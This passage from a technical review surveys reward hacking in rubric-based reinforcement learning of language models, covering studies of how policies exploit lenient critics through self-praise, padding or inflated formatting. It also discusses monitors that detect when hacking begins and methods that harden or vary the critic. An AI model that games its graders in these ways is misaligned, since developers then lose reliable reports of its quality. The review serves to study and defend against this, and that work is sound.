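These predictions apply to flaws that the policy already produces often enough. The original model gave answers with these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so Lyu and colleagues added such answers to its fine-tuning data. Without this addition, no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps. The audit covers only known kinds of bad answer, and it predicts which flaw comes first but not which one dominates later. In several runs, a second flaw that the critic accepted more often replaced the first.

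### Why a low pass rate makes flaws more attractive

The policy exploited the critic only on hard problems, those the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The critic made the same mistakes on easy problems, but they had less effect. GRPO gives each pass an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q), where q is the fraction of the group that passes. Early in training, the vulnerable critics accepted around 20% of answers on hard problems and around 64% on easy ones. The resulting advantages were about 2.0 and 0.75, so a false pass on a hard problem changed the policy more than twice as much.

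A false pass also has to compete with honest work. On average, training reinforces a trick only if the critic accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues capture this in a second score, in which the average advantage of an answer of one kind is

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where a is the share of such answers that the critic accepts.

The same formula implies a risk for critics that become stricter during training, although Lyu and colleagues did not test such a critic. Suppose a critic accepts a trick half the time and passes 60% of answers overall. The trick's average advantage is about −0.2, so training discourages it. The developer then raises the standard for honest work, and the overall pass rate falls to 20%. If the critic still accepts the trick half the time, the trick's average advantage rises to +0.75, and training encourages it. The stricter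 standard discourages the trick only if the critic now accepts it less often than the other answers. Before switching to a stricter critic, a developer should therefore check how it scores known bad attempts as well as good ones.

### Noticing the problem during training

Running a reference panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a measure that needs no critic. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalisation gap is

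gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.62 and −0.50, the gap is −0.12. A gap near zero means the policy already tends to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it. Over a set of questions, the gap estimates the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the two ways of answering.

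In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak critic, the gap stopped closing partway through training while the training reward kept rising. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was at its best left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the highest training reward. The panel's score therefore fell only slightly after its peak, and most of the harm came from continuing to train without improvement.

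The gap depends entirely on the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. For the medical policy trained under the strong critic, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but the panel rated that policy's answers below the original model's when it judged without the rubric. If a developer changes the rubric during training, gaps from before and after the change measure distance from different targets and should not be plotted on the same curve.

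Wang and colleagues instead gave a language-model agent the training logs, with the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, and asked it to find when hacking began. The agent compared early and late answers, hypothesized which feature the policy was exploiting, and used code to measure how often it occurred. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the start differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A self-praising answer may look harmless by itself, and the problem shows only when nearly every later answer contains the same praise.

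All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. Each run also had only one added bias. Real critics have several weaknesses at once, and it would be harder to tell when hacking began if it gradually exploited a mixture of them.

### Repairing the rubric first

In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for flaws in a rubric before training. One model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect. The critic scores it, and if it earns full marks, another model checks whether the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. A repair model then rewrites the rubric so the answer fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three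 rounds without an accepted change.

On nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.09% of the time on average. The best competing method averaged 73.97%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt averaged 70.11%. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.80% when it wrote an answer without trying to include a defect. The gain did not come from a longer checklist, since the repairs added few criteria. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

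Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with rubrics from several methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that adjusted for the length or style of the answers. They call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, because inflated length and formatting are common forms of it. They didn't measure how often the policies exploited the rubrics during training, and another language model graded the final answers.

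The method targets only flaws that allow full marks, so a policy could still exploit a flaw that raises a poor answer from 60% to 80% of the available reward. The repairs also depend on the model that confirms the defects, and Yang and colleagues warn that its errors can enter the rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, the measured rate of exploitation more than doubled when a different model did the final check, which suggests that this dependence could matter a great deal.

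Removing one flaw may also just lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of bad answer. When the rule blocked the kind that the policy had exploited first, the policy began exploiting another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In two runs, blocking the kind that was accepted most often made no difference, because the policy had been exploiting something else. It would therefore make sense to test a security rubric on bad attempts sampled from the policy itself, as well as those a stronger model can invent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead omits a random part of the rubric at each training step.

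### From written answers to security tasks

The policies in these experiments wrote single answers to questions, requests or mathematics problems. A security agent issues many commands and changes a real system, so code can check some of its results, which wasn't possible in the medical experiments. For example, code can check whether a password is still exposed or a service still runs, so a developer can avoid rewarding false claims about either. The critic's flaws still matter for what code can't check, such as whether an investigation was thorough or a repair was proportionate.

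Longer tasks also give the policy more chances to influence the critic with its own text and to repeat an overrated command. But exploitation may take longer to appear, because security episodes are slow and a small project runs few of them. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts per scenario, uses a certain trick in 4% of them, and is wrongly rewarded for it 60% of the time, which gives about 0.19 false rewards per scenario. If the trick had to be rewarded 200 times before it took hold, as in the quickest of Lyu and colleagues' runs, this would take about 1,000 scenarios at the initial rate, or fewer as the trick became more common. The threshold for a security agent could be quite different, but a training run of a few dozen scenarios without visible reward hacking is weak evidence that the critic is safe.

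## Training experiments with a critic that changes

Policies learn to exploit a fixed critic, so several research groups have tried changing the critic during training. Some rewrite its criteria as the policy's answers change, and some also update its weights. Others drop criteria at random, or make the critic stricter as the tasks get harder. A changing critic can outperform a fixed one for reasons unrelated to the change, such as better criteria or more training, so interpreting these results depends on what the changing critic was compared with.

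### Criteria written for the current answers

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, addresses a problem with rubrics written in advance. As a policy improves during training, its answers to a question become similar in quality and all meet broad criteria such as clarity, so such a rubric may give them all the same score.

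A short calculation shows why this matters. Let α_i be the policy's probability of choosing answer i from a set, and E_i the critic's score for that answer. The expected score is

Σ α_i E_i

Moving a small probability ε from answer j to answer i changes the expected score by ε(E_i − E_j), where E_i and E_j are the two answers' scores, so the gain from preferring one answer depends only on the gap between them. If three answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, moving a probability of 0.1 from the second to the first gains 0.03, and moving it from the second to the third gains nothing. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which scales small gaps up but leaves exact ties at zero, so ties are the main danger there. Ties are common when a critic answers yes or no to a handful of criteria.

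DynamicRubric's critic therefore reads the answers before it writes the criteria. A generator, which starts as the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, receives the question and eight answers from the current policy. It writes any number of yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 5. A verifier, which is a second, frozen language model, then applies every criterion to every answer. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Freezing the verifier keeps the meaning of a "yes" stable during training, but it also leaves any weakness in the verifier open to exploitation.

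In one example, the task is to estimate the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence and choose from ten options. The untrained generator wrote four criteria, including correct use of the formula and step-by-step reasoning. Both candidate answers met all four and tied at 15 points. After training, the generator wrote a longer list of more specific criteria, and the better answer won by 53 points to 24. The worse answer used an implausible rotation speed. Of the eight new criteria that the researchers print, one required typical values of mass and radius, but none required a plausible rotation speed. A policy could learn from such criteria to state its assumptions in detail without making them more accurate.

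### Why separation needs a direction

Each round of training has two stages. The generator learns while the policy stays fixed, and then the policy learns while the generator stays fixed. GRPO trains both. The generator earns a reward for criteria that separate the current answers:

separation = Σ w_m · v_m(1 − v_m) / Σ w_m

Here w_m is the weight of criterion m, and v_m is the share of answers that meet it. With eight answers, a criterion's value is 0.25 if four meet it, 0.11 if one does, and zero if all or none do.

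This reward does not depend on which answers are better. Suppose four of eight agents verify their repair by reading the configuration back. A criterion that rewards this check earns the generator 0.25. The opposite criterion, which rewards finishing without the check, earns the same, because swapping every yes and no turns v into 1 − v and leaves the product unchanged. But if the generator reverses all its criteria, each score E becomes 1 − E, so every advantage changes sign and the policy learns to skip the check. A criterion unrelated to quality, such as whether a report has more than three headings, can also earn the full 0.25.

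Ranked anchor answers supply the missing direction. The researchers used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each question. The generator writes its criteria after seeing only the policy's answers, and the verifier then applies those criteria to the anchors. If S_i is the score of the anchor in place i, the generator's second reward is

Σ log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) · 2^(i−1)), summed over all pairs with i < j

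where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the best anchor scores 0.4 more than the second-best, the pair contributes −0.51. A tie contributes −0.69, and reversing the criteria lowers the contribution to −0.91. The divisor gives the most weight to pairs near the top and close together in the ranking. The pair in first and second place has a weight of 1, compared with 1/6 for first and seventh and 1/32 for sixth and seventh. Because the generator never sees the anchors, it can't write criteria that merely match their wording.

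The researchers prove that the two rewards together give a lower bound on the score gap in the correct direction. But they assume that better agreement with the anchors reduces errors of direction on the policy's own answers. This assumption may fail if the policy develops a persuasive style that appears in none of the anchors.

The researchers tested the two rewards separately by measuring each version of the generator on six sets of answers with known preferences. Average accuracy was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% with separation alone and 52.7% with anchors alone. The untrained generator's average works out at 37.8%, so separation alone seems to have produced most of the improvement, and the feared reversal did not occur. The prompt probably helped prevent it, since it instructs the generator to word every criterion so that "yes" means good. The scoring also favours separation, because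 a tie counts as an error. On the answer pairs of one benchmark, JudgeBench, the untrained generator scored 36.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random tie-breaking would have raised its accuracy. The researchers did not train a policy without the anchors, so these results are little evidence of what happens when a policy has hundreds of steps to exploit irrelevant criteria.

### Fresh and stale critics

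The table gives the results of training a Qwen3-8B policy with different critics. The benchmarks cover open-ended requests and writing, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the answers.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235B model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
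| DynamicRubric, 8B generator | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

The Nemotron reward model was more accurate than the trained generator on the six preference tests, averaging 61.8% against 58.1%, yet the policy trained with Nemotron barely improved. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' proof that an accurate critic can still train a policy poorly. DynamicRubric also came first when GPT-4.1 graded the same policies. Neither grader took part in training, but a policy can learn a style that scores well with critics it never trained against, as happened on Arena-Hard in one experiment with a fixed critic. The DynamicRubric policies also improved on mathematics, science and coding questions that the researchers scored against reference answers, which is more independent evidence.

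The comparison with fixed rubrics doesn't isolate the effect of changing the critic, because the 235-billion-parameter model was given only the questions and no special training, while DynamicRubric's generator was given the answers and trained on ranked anchors. In a second experiment, which comes closer, the researchers trained a generator on the untrained policy's answers and used it to train the policy for one round. Further training on the improved policy's answers then made the generator better, while further training on the old answers could make it worse.

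They also gave the improved policy a second round of training, once with the original generator and once with the generator updated on current answers. The updated generator produced larger gains on all four benchmarks. Some of its advantage may come from the extra training rather than from the current answers. A fairer comparison would have given the original generator the same amount of extra training on old answers. Even the original generator read the current answers before writing criteria, so the experiment compares two adaptive critics rather than an adaptive critic and a fixed rubric.

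WeChat Search uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer all its online AI queries, tens of millions a day. In a live test against the previous production model, it produced statistically significant increases in total searches, time spent and positive user behaviour. Tencent withheld the figures as confidential. User behaviour is a check outside the training loop, but longer visits and more searches can mean either that people found the answers useful or that they needed more of them. The test also compared the two models as a whole, so it can't establish how much the changing critic contributed. When its aims change, Tencent refreshes the anchors in production to redirect the critic. The anchors therefore hold the standard, and replacing them changes the criteria.

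### Updating the critic at every step

DynamicRubric updates its rubric generator between stages of policy training. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead updates both the policy and the rubric generator within every training step. The two share the same frozen base model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. For every question, the policy writes several answers and the generator writes several rubrics. A fixed judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each answer under each rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over the rubrics, which reduces the influence of any single bad rubric.

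A rubric earns reward for four equally weighted qualities: the standard deviation of the scores it gives, the variety of its criteria, its similarity to a reference rubric, and its usefulness for revision. The policy revises its answers using the generated rubric, and usefulness is the resulting rise in the judge's scores under the reference rubric. Ding and colleagues describe the process as adversarial and expect it to produce increasingly demanding rubrics. But the reward doesn't include strictness itself. A rubric that every answer fails has a standard deviation of zero, the same as one that every answer passes.

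The training questions came from HealthBench, with the physicians' rubrics as the reference. Another version had no reference and used the generated rubric to measure whether the revisions helped. The table covers the policies based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and the other figures are percentages.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench, all constraints met |
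|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.48 | 56.04 | 7.82 | 47.76 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 6.04 | 32.50 |
| Changing rubrics, with reference | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.74 | 53.92 |
| Changing rubrics, no reference | 34.00 | 41.70 | 6.55 | 34.47 |

Without the reference, changing rubrics still raised the HealthBench score, but performance on the other three benchmarks fell well below that of the untrained model. DynamicRubric's test without anchors didn't train a policy on the unanchored critic, so this result supplies some of the missing evidence. A rubric that measures its own usefulness can earn reward for easy repairs. For instance, if a criterion requires a closing summary, every revision can gain points by adding one. But the fixed rubrics caused similar losses on the other benchmarks, so a lack of anchoring isn't the only possible cause.

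Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the generator's reward. The five reduced versions, including one with a frozen generator, scored between 29.14% and 34.45% on HealthBench Hard, compared with 36.64% for the full system. The frozen generator still outperformed the fixed reference rubrics, so part of the benefit came from using generated rubrics and part from continuing to train the generator.

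DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, so the final evaluation was not independent. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge could score well on every benchmark the judge graded. The physicians' criteria limit this risk on HealthBench, but the judge can still credit an answer for work it didn't do. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

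*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies changing criteria to individual steps. Its agent answers questions that require several searches, such as the founding year of the university where a certain professor taught. After each search or final answer, the critic writes three criteria for that action and scores the action on each from −1 to 1. The average is the step score s_t. The tasks stay the same throughout, as does the final check, which gives an attempt an outcome R of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

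The critic begins by imitating rubrics and scores from GPT-5.4. During reinforcement learning, each update reduces the squared difference

(Σ s_t − R)²

A second term keeps the wording of the criteria close to the critic's initial style. Without it, the critic could fill the rubric with meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores. The policy trains on R alone for the first few passes through the data, so the critic can adapt before its scores affect the policy.

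Making the scores add up to the outcome removes much of the incentive to pad an attempt. The policy's training signal for action t is the sum of the scores from that action onwards, which equals

Σ s_k over all steps − Σ s_k over the steps before t

The sum over earlier steps doesn't depend on action t and is only a baseline, so on average the policy learns from the total score, which is the critic's estimate of the outcome. If that estimate were always correct, the critic's judgements of individual steps could not change which behaviour gets the most reward. In *Kube Sec Gym*, by contrast, every extra command can add to the total.

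A policy could still gain from a confident wrong answer that the critic overrates, but the next update compares that score with the exact-match result and corrects the critic. Tian and colleagues also subtract an average for each type of step, comparing final answers only with other final answers. This weakens the argument about baselines and may give the policy little direct guidance on when to stop searching.

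ARCO had the highest exact-match accuracy in all six combinations of three datasets and two policies. Its lead over the best competing method ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. Replacing the generated criteria with three fixed ones lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 42.8% to 38.0% with one policy and from 36.4% to 35.0% with the other, which supports writing criteria for each action. None of the three ablations froze the critic's weights during reinforcement learning, so they don't test whether the critic has to keep learning.

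Two of the competing methods used a frozen judge for scoring, one with a fixed rubric for each question and the other with rubrics that evolved during training. The evolving rubrics did worse than the fixed ones in all six settings. On HotpotQA with the Qwen policy, accuracy was 32.2% with evolving rubrics, 38.0% with fixed ones and 34.4% without training. Evolving criteria can therefore reduce accuracy when the critic applying them never learns from the real outcome.

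### Checking the faults that a critic names

*RLAC* (2025) limits the critic to identifying one probable fault in an answer, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that will break a program. An external validator checks that one point. If the fault is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both models learn from these results, while the tasks and the validator stay the same.

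An answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so its true score is the minimum over all possible checks:

true score = min over c of R(c)

where R(c) is 1 if the answer passes check c. Nobody can run every possible test of a program, so the critic learns to find the check that the answer is most likely to fail. This also saves work. For biographies of eight sentences, RLAC needed about 77,000 checks to reach a factual precision of 0.889. A method that checked every fact needed about 439,000 checks and reached 0.867.

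If the validator is accurate, a fault the critic invents doesn't change the reward of either the policy or the critic. The rate of false rejections, m in the earlier formula 1 − m − f, therefore falls to zero. The validator does not reduce f, the rate of false passes. If the critic finds a real fault with probability d, a faulty answer still earns 1 − d on average, so sound work earns d more than faulty work. Validation also limits persuasion, because the policy's text can distract the critic from a fault but can't change the result of the check.

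A security environment could use the same arrangement. A simulated penetration tester might suspect that a service account can still read stored passwords, and the environment could check this with the Kubernetes command that reports whether an account may perform a given action. A complaint that a repair was disproportionate would have no such check, so the CISO's preferences would still depend on opinion.

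The validator has to be reliable. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, factual precision fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. They also compared the learning critic with a frozen one on biographies by Qwen3-4B:

| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
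| Learning critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The policy trained with the frozen critic had higher precision because it wrote fewer facts, both correct and incorrect. *RLAC* regards this as avoidance rather than real improvement, although a reader mainly concerned with errors might prefer the shorter biographies. A security critic that only looks for false findings would likewise encourage an agent to report fewer findings overall, so the reward would need a separate term for coverage.

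In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. A falling share could mean that the programs contained fewer errors, but the policy trained with the learning critic also solved more problems on the HumanEval benchmark, 93.3% against 92.1%. That gap is about two of the 164 problems, so it is weak evidence by itself. The coding benchmarks were separate from the training validator, but the final measure for biographies came from the same fact-checking system that supplied the reward.

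### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* varies which criteria count toward the reward, without writing new ones. At each training step, it ignores a random share of a question's criteria but always keeps at least three. The critic, the questions and the full rubric stay the same. The critic still judges every criterion in a single call, so the method takes no extra compute.

All 16 answers to a question must be scored on the same subset of criteria, and the next step draws a new subset. Otherwise, equally good answers could get different rewards. Suppose a rubric has six criteria and two answers both meet only the first three. If the first answer is scored on criteria one to three and the second on criteria four to six, their rewards are 1 and 0.

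Random removal makes rewards noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. If each criterion has probability f of removal, an answer's lead over its group has variance

f(1 − f) Σ c_k²

where c_k is the part of the lead that comes from criterion k. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick aimed at one criterion. The trick still pays on average, so dropout may slow its spread without stopping it. The researchers call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

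The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the critic during training and a stronger critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure quality on test sets that differed from the training data. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies, in per cent. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
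|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Peak scores were almost the same with and without dropout, so dropout helped mainly by reducing the later decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a policy about ten points better than the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

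In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria lowered the score late in training to half a point below that of ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. The smaller policies had no consistent best removal rate, and one of them gained nothing in medicine when 50% of the criteria were removed. Each condition was run only once.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing, removing each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which further improved quality in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

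They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. Late in training, it scored 27.0% in medicine, below the 28.2% of ordinary training. DynamicRubric's separation reward favours the same kind of criteria. If the policy is starting to use a trick, some answers contain it and others don't, so the criterion it exploits separates them well and gains even more influence. Unlike a method that reweights a fixed rubric, DynamicRubric can write other criteria and check their direction with anchors.

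With random dropout, any criterion may disappear at the next step, but each keeps the same average influence throughout training, so the policy has no reason to unlearn what it learned earlier. A planned sequence of increasingly strict reviewers instead applies one standard for a whole stage. In the experiments with added biases, policies began to exploit a fixed critic after 68 to 478 steps, so a stage of several hundred steps could be long enough for exploitation to begin. Any weakness that all the reviewers share would also remain exploitable in every stage.

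### Strictness that rises with task difficulty

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, a system that ties its critic to a curriculum. One 8-billion-parameter model writes the tasks, simulates the user and the tools' responses, and judges each attempt. A separate policy, the agent, learns to complete the tasks by calling tools. The judging prompt includes the current difficulty, the user's goal and the tools the agent should call. The agent doesn't see which tools are expected, so judging is easier than solving, as in Kube Sec Gym.

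The difficulty D runs from 1 to 100 and changes after each batch. It rises by 3 if the average reward exceeds 0.5, falls by 3 if the average is below 0, and otherwise stays the same. As D rises, the agent gets more tools and less specific instructions, and the users become less expert and make vaguer requests. The critic also adds criteria in five levels. It first checks whether the agent met the user's goal, and then whether it used the expected tools correctly, avoided hallucination, avoided redundant attempts and worked efficiently. An attempt receives a reward of +1 if it meets all the current criteria, 0 if it meets most of them, and −1 if it meets few or contains a severe error.

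Because of the middle reward, adding criteria can reverse the ranking of two attempts, even though an attempt that passes all five criteria would also have passed the first one alone. Suppose attempt A reaches the goal with the right tools but invents a detail, repeats calls and wastes steps, while attempt B misses the goal but meets the other four criteria. At the first level, which checks only the goal, A earns +1 and B earns −1. At the fifth level, A meets two of the five criteria and may earn −1, while B meets four and may earn 0. Counting the other criteria only when the goal is met would prevent this reversal.

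The average reward also depends on both the agent's ability and the critic's standard. Suppose 70% of attempts earn +1, 20% earn 0 and 10% earn −1, for an average of 0.6. The difficulty then rises, and the critic begins to penalise redundant attempts. If half the previous passes now earn 0, the average drops to 0.25 although the agent hasn't changed. The difficulty stays at that level until the agent wastes fewer calls or learns to hide the waste. The experiments on fixed material suggest that critics have trouble telling repetition from useful exploration, so this criterion may be hard to enforce.

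For half the tasks, settings such as the number of tools and the user's expertise are chosen at random from the range up to the current difficulty. The critic's criteria are not randomized this way, so a strict critic can judge an easy task late in training. The training logs could therefore help separate the effect of a stricter critic from the effect of harder tasks.

Tang and colleagues tested their policies on two public tool-use benchmarks, BFCL v4 and τ²-bench, which were separate from the training critic. A policy based on Qwen3-8B-Base had the best score in five of six categories and went from 0 to 7.88 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where competing methods barely improved. These results show that training in a fully simulated environment can work, but they don't measure the contribution of the stricter criteria because they compare the whole system with other training methods.

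### Testing strictness on fixed tasks

The table sorts the experiments by what changed during training and by who or what evaluated the final policy.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | Static comparison | Final evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicRubric | Criteria and generator's weights | Questions, verifier, anchors | Fixed rubrics, stale generator | Other language models, reference answers, user behaviour |
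| *EvoRubrics* | Criteria and generator's weights | Questions, judge, reference rubrics | Fixed rubrics, frozen generator | The training judge |
| *ARCO* | Criteria and critic's weights | Questions, exact-match check | Three fixed criteria | Exact match on other questions |
| *RLAC* | Critic's weights and the faults it names | Tasks, validator | Frozen critic | The training validator for biographies, separate benchmarks for code |
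| *Rubric Dropout* | Random choice of criteria | Questions, full rubric, critic | Full rubric at every step | A stronger critic from another company |
| Tang and colleagues | Number of criteria and difficulty of tasks | The model that judges | None in the main comparison | Public benchmarks |

None of the six raises an expert critic's strictness while the tasks stay the same. Four training runs would isolate that effect. All four would use the same security scenarios, starting policy, critic and number of steps, and they would differ only in the score an attempt needs in order to pass:

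- **Fixed lenient:** 0.5 throughout.
- **Fixed strict:** 0.9 throughout.
- **Rising:** 0.5 for the first third of training, 0.7 for the second and 0.9 for the last.
- **Shuffled:** 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, in random order, with one pass mark for all attempts in a group.

If the rising standard beats the lenient one, stricter scoring helps at some point. If it also beats the strict one, the easier start helped, most likely because an untrained policy almost never reaches 0.9 and so learns nothing. The shuffled run uses the same mix of pass marks as the rising run, so any difference between them must come from the order. If they perform equally well, the developer needs varied pass marks but no curriculum.

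The evaluation should use one standard for all four policies, on scenarios kept out of training. Programmatic checks can cover the faults and the services that must keep running, and a critic not used in training can score the rest. Rewards from the training runs would not be comparable, since the lenient run's easier standard would almost certainly give it the highest pass rate.

A second set of runs could test a change of criteria by replacing the pass marks with three expert critics: the auditor, the penetration tester and the CISO. Comparing the two sets would show whether the expert roles have any benefit beyond stricter scoring.

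Each condition would need several runs. If the results of repeated runs of one condition have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a developer would need about seven runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two conditions.

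## Reports from builders and from deployed systems

Few people who build training environments can pay for dozens of controlled runs, and many instead publish accounts of what went wrong. These accounts can show that a failure happens in practice, but not how often, because builders whose runs went smoothly have less to write about. Hackathon entries are further biased because the judges of the March 2026 event also scored storytelling, and a collapse followed by a recovery makes a good story. Companies with deployed products may disclose even less. Tencent, for example, withheld the figures from its live test of DynamicRubric.

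### Rewards that stop rising

*Kube Sec Gym* is a copy of Kube SRE Gym, an environment that trains a small model to repair failures in a Kubernetes cluster. The developers of Kube Sec Gym report that an over-generous reward in the original let the model stop improving at a reward of 3.0 to 3.5. Their account is second-hand and gives no reward curve or number of runs. They expect the same plateau in their own environment unless the critic is strict about partial repairs. They write that fixing two of three faults should not earn 90% of the full reward.

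A calculation with invented values shows how such generous partial credit could stop learning. Suppose an agent receives 3.5 for a complete repair, 3.15 for fixing two of three faults, and −2 for running out of commands. If it tries to fix the third fault and succeeds in time with probability p, its average reward is 3.5p − 2(1 − p). This exceeds 3.15 only if p is above about 94%, so an agent with a 90% chance of success does better by stopping at two. If the partial repair received half the full reward, the threshold would drop to 68%.

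The plateau could have another cause, though. An average reward of 3.3 can come from an agent that leaves one fault open in every attempt, or from one that earns 7 in 59% of its attempts and −2 in the rest. Less partial credit might help the first agent but would do nothing for the second, which needs to fail less often. A developer would have to read the attempts, or at least plot the individual rewards, to tell the two apart.

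Two other builders describe a more complete stall. In *Teaching a 0.5B Model to Be an Executive Assistant*, a hackathon entrant reports that 90 minutes of GRPO training lowered the model's score from 0.493 to 0.200 on easy tasks, from 0.348 to 0.200 on medium ones and from 0.331 to 0.186 on hard ones. The model had settled on a single response that scored about 0.2 whatever the task. When every attempt gives the same response, GRPO has nothing to compare and cannot move the model away from it. In *When my RL agent started writing about Star Wars*, Basha describes a model that was supposed to sort IT problems but wrote about cinema history because that was the easiest way to earn reward. The training loss had stayed at 0.0 for half an hour. In ordinary supervised learning, a flat loss can mean that a model has finished learning, so a builder who looks only at the chart may mistake such a stall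 for success.

### Faults in the environment

Kube Sec Gym's developers list several faults that they expect training to reveal, and one that they have already observed. In early trials, the program that interprets the agent's commands rejected a correct command to delete a grant of administrator rights, because the program had been written for the original environment's failures. The table separates this fault from the expected ones and gives the likely effect of each.

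| Fault | Status | Effect on step scores | Effect on the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment rejects a correct command | Observed | The critic may mark the command down because it produced an error | The security fault remains, so the attempt fails |
| The critic sees only part of a long list of permissions | Expected | Removing a permission that the critic can't see may look pointless | The critic may reject a correct repair |
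| The critic misreads a restored network rule as missing | Expected | The repair may look ineffective | The critic rejects a correct repair |
| The check runs before the repair takes effect | Expected | The next observation may show the old state | The check fails a correct repair |
| The environment classifies a permissions listing as a repair | Expected | The agent may lose 0.3 and miss the 0.2 bonus for correct order | None directly |

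The observed fault would also distort the curriculum. The scenario designer concentrates on faults that the agent fails to repair, but it can't tell whether the agent lacks a skill or the environment is rejecting the right answer. It would keep producing a fault that the agent has no working command to fix. All eight attempts would score −2, so the agent would learn nothing from them.

Besides adding noise, an early check may affect what the agent learns. If the environment checks the cluster only once, an agent that stops immediately after its repair will sometimes fail, while an agent that issues one more command gives the repair time to take effect. Training will reinforce the extra command. The developer may believe that the agent has learned to verify its work, although any slow command would have worked as well. If the environment repeats the check after every command, the agent needs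 only one extra command after an early check, unless it has already used all 16.

A developer can find many of these faults before training by running a scripted agent that knows the right answers. *sre-enginnerllm*, a similar environment for repairing online services, has a command that runs such an agent on all 12 of its scenario templates. If a correct script fails, the error is in the environment or the critic. A second script that leaves one problem unrepaired would test whether an incomplete repair is wrongly accepted.

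Wright (2026) warns in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that a broken harness, the software that runs the agent and its tasks, makes a model worse. Wright works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and bases the warning on years of reading agents' attempts. The introduction to her article lists other complaints that large AI companies have about suppliers of training environments, including that the suppliers don't read the attempts or employ experts in the field.

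Kube Sec Gym's developers plan to repair the environment whenever training exposes a bug. This is sensible, but rewards from before and after a fix to the critic shouldn't be plotted on the same curve.

### Reviewers that the main run left out

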